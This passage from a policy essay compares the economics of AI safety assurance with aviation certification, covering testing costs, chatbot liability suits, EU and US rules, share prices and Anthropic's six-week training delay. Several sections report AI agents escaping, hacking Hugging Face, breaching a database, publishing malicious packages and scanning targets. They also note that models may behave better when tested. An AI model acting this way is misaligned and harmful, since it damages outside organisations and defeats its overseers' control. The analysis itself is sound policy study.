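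DO-178C accepts a similar argument for Level E software, whose failure can't affect safety. The argument no longer holds once the software can do more, as happened when Boeing gave MCAS greater control over the stabiliser without updating the safety assessment. AI developers make their models more capable on purpose, so a safety case that rests on limited capabilities gets weaker with each release.

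METR had relied on this kind of argument before, when METR (2025) agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, partly because their capabilities were limited. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the agreement about Claude Opus 4.6 was based partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. Like an aircraft's service history, this evidence is useful but available only after the product is in use.

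By November METR was less sure how limited the capabilities were. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger of AI speeding up research and development, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

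### What more money could buy

The four developers could afford the avionics ratio, though finding enough qualified people might be harder than paying them. If half of their 11,000 employees are technical, a one-to-one ratio would require 2,750 people in assurance, about 2,400 more than Olson counted. At $1 million each, the additional staff would cost the four companies $2.4 billion a year together. Anthropic alone spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in six months.

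More staff could probably fix some of the known weaknesses. Anthropic's first scan for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that included a fourth incident, which the company discovered while gathering material for METR. It also took eleven months to notice a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company hadn't adequately supported an earlier conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Independent reviewers, wider surveys and regular checks of the filters are ordinary quality assurance, and avionics firms have paid for equivalent work for decades.

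Money could also buy far more testing. By the rule used earlier for SILs, to be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in *n* uses, a developer needs about 3*n* tests without a failure. If a billion people each used a model once a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 failures a day. To show that the model would average less than one failure a day, the developer would need about three billion tests. At a hypothetical ten cents each, those tests would cost $300 million, about 3% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in half a year.

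Those tests would be convincing only if they resembled real use and the developer could recognise every failure. A model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested, and Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk assessment. More tests of the same kind wouldn't remove that doubt, and the developer would have to repeat them for each new model.

The remaining gap is in methods. Harpia's engineers could estimate their effort from the expected size of the program because they knew what evidence DO-178C would require. Nobody yet knows what evidence would rule out a hidden misalignment in a highly capable model, so a developer can fund research on the question but can't estimate how much it will cost to answer.

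## Liability and market access for frontier AI developers

Avionics firms pay for verification mainly because they can't sell without it, and to a small extent because an accident could bring lawsuits. Frontier AI developers already face many lawsuits, but in most places they can release a model without anyone's approval.

### Chatbot suits in American courts

No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by late October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's review of court records. The most important ruling came in May 2025, in a suit Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that product liability didn't apply because its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability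 Law*).

The judge let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app itself, such as an alleged lack of age checks, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. This distinction could exclude much of what frontier developers' safety teams work on from product liability. Unlike a missing age check, which is an ordinary software fault, a harmful answer comes from the model's weights and might count as expression.

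Law firms disagree about how far the ruling goes. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) reads it to mean that the app is a product when the defect lies in its design. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) reads it more narrowly, as leaving the question open. The case won't resolve the question, because the parties agreed to settle and Garcia dropped the suit in October 2026.

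Other courts are now considering whether ChatGPT is a product. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve suits against OpenAI as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In its filings there, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that ChatGPT can't be a product.

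Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service affects what assurance is worth to a developer. Strict liability generally applies only to products, so records of thorough testing would be a better defence if ChatGPT is a service.

State governments have mostly avoided the question by using consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight states sued on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas sued later in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

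A company can reduce its exposure to such claims by making its product safer or, more cheaply, by promising less. The states' evidence includes OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research. If the argument based on that pledge succeeds, other developers may become more reluctant to make measurable commitments.

Some suits concern AI agents acting without instructions. Iowa's suit includes a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over a series of such incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had escaped and hacked another company's platform. The groups want a court order rather than damages. An order could force developers to change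 their testing, whereas damages would let them decide whether the change was worth its cost.

### The revised European directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive defines software as a product and covers AI systems. EU countries have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

An injured person will still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. It must also presume a defect if the product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A developer that neglects such rules could therefore be fined and also find it harder to defend itself in court.

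The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. Only individuals can claim, so if an AI agent broke into a company's network, the company would need to rely on other law.

Courts in Europe have also begun to rule on AI output under existing law. According to Techdirt, a Munich court has temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, unlike ordinary search results. The same reasoning would make it harder for a developer to argue that its chatbot's words are somebody else's, although this wasn't a product liability ruling.

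### Insurers and protected certificates

Some insurers would rather exclude AI risk than price it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

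Other firms have started selling insurance for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, ties insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. A SIL certificate can similarly reassure a plant's insurer. An insurer that writes its own standard has a financial reason to make the standard predict losses, but it also wants enough firms to pass so that it has customers.

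Some legislators have proposed protecting AI developers from lawsuits in exchange for certification or disclosure. An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let state-licensed private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against suits for injury or property damage. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 offered developers conditional immunity for certain professional uses if they published technical documents about their models.

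Suppose a developer expects to pay $80 million in damages, and a $30 million certificate would shield it from three-quarters of them. The developer would save $60 million in damages, for a net gain of $30 million. The public would benefit only if the work required for the certificate prevented more harm than the threat of those damages would have. That is hard to judge when nobody knows which safety work is effective. SB 813 would have given developers a stronger defence than a type certificate does, since a type certificate didn't block the lawsuit over the Lycoming engine.

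### Why the harm is hard to charge to the developer

After an air crash, investigators have wreckage, flight recorders and usually only one aircraft to explain. A lawsuit over a chatbot may have equally good records, because the company often has the conversations. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the father of a 15-year-old boy who died said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. But a jury would have to decide what would have happened without the chatbot, which transcripts can't show.

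Harm that happens elsewhere is harder to trace to a particular model. If a criminal planned an attack with help from several AI models, public websites and a skilled friend, the victims would struggle to prove that the attack depended on any one model. Each developer could argue that the other models, or the websites, would have been enough without its own.

Many harms also involve a user's own decision. In one of the Florida shooting cases, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT gave a woman a "personalized plan" to kill her husband.

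Aircraft makers face a milder version of this problem. Pilots contribute to many crashes, but they are trained and licensed, and a manufacturer has to allow for their likely mistakes, as Boeing failed to do with MCAS. An AI developer can't choose its users, though it can monitor some of them and block some requests. If courts hold developers responsible only for output that leads directly to injury, developers will have less financial reason to pay for those safeguards.

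Other harms are too small for any one person to sue over. If bad tax advice cost each of a million users $20, the total would be $20 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $20. Class actions and suits by states can partly solve this problem. The October suits against OpenAI mention poor tax advice.

### Damages beyond a developer's assets

Liability can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion, including everything its shareholders could lose in bankruptcy. Its model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a $100 million safety measure would halve that chance. The table shows the average loss the measure would avoid.

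| Size of the catastrophe | Saved for everyone | Saved for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 million | $5 million |
| $50 billion | $25 million | $25 million |
| $200 billion | $100 million | $25 million |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $25 million |

For the trillion-dollar catastrophe, the measure would save society five times its cost but save the developer only a quarter of its cost, so the developer wouldn't buy it. This would be true even if courts worked perfectly and every victim could prove the cause.

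The limit also distorts which measures a developer chooses. An emergency shutdown system might reduce the damage from a catastrophe from $1 trillion to $100 billion without making the catastrophe less likely. At the same 0.1% chance, that would save society $900 million on average but save the developer nothing, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

Ordinary insurance wouldn't cover a catastrophic loss. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.03% of a trillion-dollar loss.

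The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that a developer pays for the larger risk while it still has the money. In the trillion-dollar case, victims would be unable to recover $950 billion of their losses. At a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the expected unrecoverable loss is $950 million. If the chance of a smaller accident were 10%, a court would have to award $9.5 billion after each one to cover that loss. If it were 1%, the award would have to be $95 billion, more than the company is worth. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times compensatory damages, so American courts would probably reject awards this large unless legislators changed the law.

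Character.AI is a small-scale example of the problem. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million of debt and a $20 million opening bid from Disney for its assets. At that sale price, creditors would recover at most 40 cents on the dollar, on average. If the company also owed a hypothetical $50 million in damages, they would recover at most 20 cents.

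Character.AI mainly blamed high development costs, but *An Update on Character.ai* (Character.AI Team, 2026) also mentions legal and regulatory difficulties. Lawsuits can therefore put pressure on a company before any court has found it liable. Character.AI is much smaller than a frontier developer, though, so similar suits would threaten OpenAI less.

### Release first, investigation later

For frontier models, the EU AI Act has no equivalent of the aircraft type certificate. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They don't have to wait for the European Commission to approve the results.

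Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, demand changes, restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or $32.6 billion a year at that rate. The largest fine would then be about $980 million, roughly what the company spent on computing power and infrastructure every three weeks.

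If Anthropic put the chance of that fine at 10%, it would pay up to $98 million for work that eliminated the risk. The Commission's power to withdraw a model is a stronger threat, but it resembles the grounding of the 737 MAX more than a type certificate, because the Commission would use it on a product that people already depend on. Withdrawal would therefore be expensive for the developer and politically difficult for the Commission.

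The first test may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or January. OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission says it has so far only requested information and is assessing the replies. The AI Office, its enforcement arm, had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of a Euronews report.

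American rules are weaker. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The table compares the rules as legislators passed them.

| | Aircraft type certificate | EU AI Act, most capable models | California SB 53 |
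|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release? | Yes | No | No |
| Who first judges the evidence? | The regulator or its delegates | The developer | The developer |
| Main sanction | No ordinary sales | Restriction or withdrawal; fine of up to 3% of turnover | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

A $1 million penalty is about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the 2026 rate. The California law may still influence developers because it makes their safety plans public, and plaintiffs can use a company's breach of its own plan as evidence.

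State rules could also prove temporary. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Some members of Congress, however, want stricter federal rules. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan Senate proposal to impose civil and criminal liability on makers and users of advanced models for misuse of the models.

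### Models that never go on sale

An aircraft maker earns almost nothing from a plane it can't legally sell, but an AI developer can profit from a model it never releases by using it to write software, run experiments and help train the next model. A rule that applies only at the point of sale would therefore miss some valuable uses of a model, and possibly some of the most dangerous ones.

The EU AI Act largely has this gap because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether it covers the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission takes that view and the courts agree, developers will have to produce safety evidence much earlier. If not, a company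 could avoid many of the Act's duties by delaying release, though it would give up income from customers.

California's law goes a little further by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers don't need the state's approval for that use.

Aviation closes this gap by requiring an American manufacturer to get an experimental certificate from the FAA before it can fly even its own prototype. The FAA can also limit where the aircraft flies and who is on board. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to get approval before giving a new model access to their own networks or the internet. This rule would have applied to the tests that led to the break-ins. It would be harder to enforce than the aviation rule, because an inspector can see an aircraft take off but might never learn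 that a company had started running a model.

### Something specific to certify

A regulator can fairly refuse a type certificate only if the applicant can find out in advance what evidence is sufficient. DO-178C gives every Level A developer the same 71 objectives. The EU's nearest equivalent for frontier models is a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Developers who follow its safety chapter define their own levels of risk, state which are acceptable, and explain how they will decide whether a model is within the acceptable levels.

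An auditor can check whether a company followed such a plan, but two companies could follow the code and accept quite different risks. A stricter standard could set common limits, such as the share of harmful requests that a model may answer in a fixed test. Developers could then train their models to pass it, so the regulator would need secret tests that it replaced often. Even those couldn't rule out hidden misalignment.

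Business customers could demand a standard even if governments didn't, as plant owners do with SIL certificates. There is some sign of this. In January 2025 Anthropic announced its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and presented it partly as reassurance for customers. But the certificate covers how a company organises its work, and a well-managed company could still release a dangerous model. Fenton and Neil found the same weakness in software standards generally.

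Customers have obtained more direct protection against copyright claims. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all promise to defend many business customers who are sued over a model's output. This suggests that business buyers can win concessions on risks they bear themselves. They have less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

### What compliance would cost

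When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated the cost of compliance for an average "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants. It assumed the system itself would cost about €170,000.

| | Estimated cost | Share of the system's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–€7,000 | 3.5–4.1% |
| Verification | €3,000–€7,500 | 1.8–4.4% |
| Total | €9,000–€14,500 | 5.3–8.5% |

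These shares are well below the 25–150% that DO-178C is estimated to add to the cost of software. The Commission produced its figures before anyone had complied, and it had an interest in making its proposal look affordable. The Commission's figures are also a poor guide to compliance costs for frontier models, which are subject to different duties and cost far more to develop.

For a frontier developer, the share could be smaller still. If compliance required 200 more staff at $1 million each and $100 million of computing power a year, it would cost $300 million annually. That is 1.7% of Anthropic's annualized spending on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, which is similar to the rough estimate of 1% of sales for certified software on a successful airliner.

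A European type certificate for AI might cost a developer more in delayed revenue than in staff. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month (again an invented figure), a three-month review would delay $3 billion of revenue, ten times the annual cost of compliance in the example. The loss would be smaller if every rival had to wait too, since customers couldn't switch to a newer model, but a developer that waited alone would lose some customers for good.

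## Accident reputation and incumbents' interests in frontier AI

An unsafe model can cost its developer money even without a lawsuit or a fine, because customers can switch to a rival, investors can sell their shares and staff can resign. The incidents of July 2026 gave all three groups a reason to leave. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed Claude's break-ins soon afterwards. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one Claude model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

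### Customers and revenue after the incidents

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many customers OpenAI or Anthropic lost that summer, and fast growth would hide a loss. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, or about 23% a month. A company growing at that rate could lose a tenth of its revenue in one month and still grow by about 11% that month.

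The incidents didn't stop Anthropic from raising money. Its initial public offering in November raised a record $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The shares sold for $83 each, above the planned range of $70–$78 (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*), although the prospectus warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors might have paid more without the incidents, but the sale shows that their confidence hadn't collapsed.

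### Too little trading for an event study

Studies of airline crashes measured lost reputation through share prices. Nobody could do this for the July incidents, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares at the time. Research on AI and share prices has mostly looked at things other than lost reputation. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* tests how shares move around new model releases. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) found that news in February 2026 about AI's capabilities did the most harm to companies whose revenue those capabilities threatened.

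*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to test whether shares sensitive to news of AI risks earn different returns, and found that the answer depended on the type of risk. But the articles covered AI in general, so the result is weak evidence of what a failure costs the developer responsible. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved, and found that the filings had covered the relevant risk in half the cases. Disclosure seemed to catch up with the risks only where somebody could hold the company to account. The study left the effect on share prices to future research.

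Anthropic's shares have traded since 19 November, and it is tempting to read a verdict on safety into them.

| Date | News | Anthropic's shares | What else could explain the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | First day of trading, a day after critics called the company unsafe | Closed 17% above the offer price | Demand for a famous new share; the Nasdaq index fell 2.3% |
| 24 November | No obvious news | Fell 12–13% during the day | A wider sell-off in AI shares |
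| 30 November | Anthropic delayed training its next model | Closed up 15.9% | Bargain-hunting; other AI shares also rose |
| 4 December | Reports of planned EU investigations | Fell 7% during the morning | Unclear |

The rise on 30 November added about $190 billion to the company's value. The Korean news report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) attributes it to both greater trust in the company and buyers looking for a bargain after the previous week's fall. The Nasdaq rose 1.45% that day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026), so the general market explains little of the jump. The fall on 4 December probably had nothing to do with the EU, because the Chinese financial site Eastmoney reported the fall at 10:07 a.m. New York time, about three hours before its first news flash on the investigations.

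Researchers can't detect a modest loss of reputation from a single incident when a share price moves this much. Airlines' shares fell about 2% on average when the airlines were to blame for a crash. If an AI developer's shares typically moved by 5% a day for other reasons, researchers would need about 25 similar incidents to detect a 2% effect. Averaging across 25 incidents would reduce the standard error to 1% (5% ÷ √25), and they would want an effect at least twice that size. A 2% fall would still cost Anthropic's shareholders about $28 billion, enough to pay for a great deal of testing.

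### Why crashes hurt reputations more

The public learns of an aircraft crash immediately. An independent body such as the NTSB then determines and publishes the cause, so investors and customers know whom to blame. Passengers have a strong reason to care because their own lives are at risk. They can check the type of aircraft before they book, and airlines can order from another manufacturer.

The AI incidents had almost none of these features. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without their developers noticing. Anthropic did not start looking for similar cases until two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the public learned of them because Anthropic chose to publish. A company that expects to lose customers by reporting an incident has a reason not to look hard for one, so fear for its reputation could even make incidents less likely to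 come to light.

The victims were also outsiders rather than customers. A bank that uses Claude to write software lost nothing when Claude broke into another organisation's database, and the bank may be paying partly for the skill that made the break-in possible. Customers who objected had few alternatives, since Meta had a similar escape.

Public records of AI incidents are growing, but they don't establish causes as an accident investigation would. The Stanford AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). *The Watchtower Imperative* calls such figures severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only of serious cases. AI use also grew over those years, so the counts alone can't show whether AI became more dangerous per use.

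Journalists, users and researchers supply the reports in the AI Incident Database, one of the main collections, as *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains. The database therefore misses incidents they never hear about. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) identified 20 trading errors by AI systems described on financial regulators' websites and found none of them in four well-known incident databases. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) proposed adding the technical cause of each failure to incident records. But it relied on public articles, and journalists seldom have access to a model's training data or internal logs.

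Some of this may change. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get roughly the access of an employee. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require developers to disclose serious incidents. An embedded evaluator could report an incident the company had missed or would rather not publish, but only if the company can't dismiss the evaluator or veto the report, powers that aircraft makers don't have over the NTSB.

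### The six-week delay

If customers don't punish unsafe developers, voluntary restraint is harder to explain as ordinary self-interest. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. That is a large shift if Olson's count is right, because the count implies that Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had only about 170 full-time safety staff.

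Amodei argues that safety can spread through competition, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he gave the example of the company holding back its first version of Claude for about six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT and surprised the market.

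That earlier delay probably cost Anthropic more than the new one will. If a new model brought in an extra $1 billion a month, as assumed earlier, a six-week delay would cost about $1.4 billion, or 0.1% of the company's $1.42 trillion market value. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Whether six weeks is that substantial depends on what the company does during the delay.

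The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Anthropic's six-week delay of one large training run will slow AI development very little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland suspects the estimate is slightly too low.

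The group expects more from Anthropic's other promise, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. If Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months. These figures come from a model of something that has never happened. The group favours a much longer slowdown, so it has no reason to flatter Anthropic. Even if the true effect of the training delay were five times the group's estimate, it would still be only 10 to 15 days.

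However, Lifland's figure doesn't measure all the intended benefits of the delay. Six weeks spent making the weights harder to steal could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date.

Outsiders also can't check how much of the delay is real. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggests that Anthropic may have just finished a round of training and would have spent the time refining those models anyway. Another replies that a staff member would probably expose a fake pause. After some earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of companies deciding case by case.

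### "Not a safe AI company"

Twelve days before the announcement, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, had organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on Anthropic. The statement accuses the company of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It says Anthropic uses "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, even though the company has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

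The signatories agree about little besides Anthropic. They include Nate Soares, whose institute wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of speeding it up. Some also have a commercial interest. Thomas Wolf, for example, co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes models that compete with Anthropic's, though it was also the victim of OpenAI's agents. The charges may still be true, and the central one is easy to confirm because Amodei himself describes both the danger and the race.

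Anthropic's reply is, in effect, that stopping alone would do no good. A report it published in June argued that a developer that paused by itself would fall behind its rivals, according to a summary from Fudan University. This argument has some force if rivals are less careful, but it also justifies almost any amount of racing, since each developer can believe the same about the others. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September likewise wrote publicly that its staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026).

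Resignations like this suggest that a reputation for safety matters more in hiring than in sales. Amodei also explains the Race to the Top mainly through recruiting. Skilled researchers are scarce, they know more than customers do about what happens inside the company, and many of them care about the risk to the world. Hiring therefore gives developers a reason to spend money on safety, one that avionics firms mostly lack. But it also favors measures that impress researchers, such as published alignment work, over routine checks that outsiders wouldn't notice.

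### Who has asked for binding rules

Anthropic has generally been the developer most willing to accept regulation. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of very expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic said after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill, and a year later Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed Europe's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Meta refused.

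Anthropic has since asked for much more. In June 2026 Amodei proposed rules modelled on the FAA's, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). Independent testers would examine the largest models for dangers such as help with bioweapons, and the government could block an unsafe release. In his November essay, Amodei proposed extending the government's power to models that a company uses only internally.

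OpenAI joined Anthropic in endorsing a letter from more than 1,100 AI workers asking the US government to help pace AI development, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. But after a short delay, it also signed an industry letter, led by Nvidia and Microsoft, urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. Anthropic didn't sign that letter. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains from having many developers, while Anthropic gains from having fewer competitors.

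Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to protect itself from competitors. Amodei (2026) acknowledges the accusation in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The usual reply is that the rules exempt small firms. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and Amodei's testing proposal also has a computing threshold. A start-up that adapts someone else's model would have few or no duties under these rules.

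Some of Anthropic's requests also count against the accusation. A firm trying to protect itself would probably want one lenient federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded compliant firms from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas and says that complying with regulation shouldn't protect a company from liability. But these positions are easy to take in an essay, and the bill text the company's lobbyists ask for would be better evidence.

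### Would assurance costs keep newcomers out?

The thresholds protect small firms but not firms trying to become large. Those growing firms would have the most trouble paying the previous section's hypothetical compliance bill of $300 million a year.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Compliance as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its rate in the first half of 2026 | $32.6 billion | 0.9% |
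| A mid-sized rival | $5 billion | 6% |
| A firm just above SB 53's revenue threshold | $500 million | 60% |

A compliance cost this large would give the smallest of these firms a strong incentive to stay under the threshold. SB 53's publishing and reporting duties cost far less. Rules like the ones Amodei proposes would cost more, but a regulator could weaken that incentive by phasing in the duties as a firm grows.

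Spending on computing power may be a better comparison than revenue. To compete with Anthropic, a newcomer would have to buy computing power on something like the same scale, and an investor willing to pay for that is unlikely to be deterred by another 1.7%. Certification can be a large part of a new avionics supplier's costs, but the price of computing power already keeps nearly everyone out of frontier AI, so assurance costs could add little to the barrier.

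Whether a rule favors incumbents depends more on the kind of rule than on its cost. Amodei wants the government to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Someone would have to judge whether the improvements were sufficient, and a company with hundreds of safety researchers would be more likely to win that argument than a newcomer with ten. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that developers use for AI research. A cap would constrain the biggest developers first, so lobbying for one would be a strange way for them to protect themselves.

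Amodei's waiting period would also hurt leaders more than followers, because it applies to models with significantly greater capabilities. While the leader waited, a rival with a weaker model could keep catching up.

### Open-weight and foreign rivals

Some developers publish their models' weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. These open-weight models limit what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge, since a customer who finds Claude too expensive can run a free model on rented computers. Safety rules could also hurt open-weight developers more than other rivals. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor users, block dangerous requests or withdraw a faulty version, as a closed developer can. If a rule required these controls, an open-weight developer couldn't comply however much it spent.

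The accusation of regulatory capture is therefore more plausible here than it is for compliance costs. Such a rule could still be justified, because the lack of control that makes compliance impossible is also dangerous. Anthropic's refusal to sign the open-source letter is consistent with either self-interest or concern about that danger.

Foreign competition, however, gives American AI developers less reason to favor strict rules as a way to raise rivals' costs. Foreign aircraft makers have to satisfy the FAA before they can sell to American airlines, but a Chinese AI developer can publish its weights online without asking any American agency. Strict American rules would therefore raise costs for Anthropic and OpenAI but not for some of their rivals.

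Delay would probably hurt them more than the added cost. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would set the Americans back by two months. If Chinese developers lost no time, that would use up a sixth to a third of the lead.

Amodei's answer is to restrict the rivals too. He wants the United States to keep its controls on exports of advanced chips to China and to seek a safety agreement with China. Whatever their merits for national security, chip controls would protect American developers from competition more directly than any testing rule. Lifland thinks that safety requires years of slower progress and that the lead is far too short to allow it, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.
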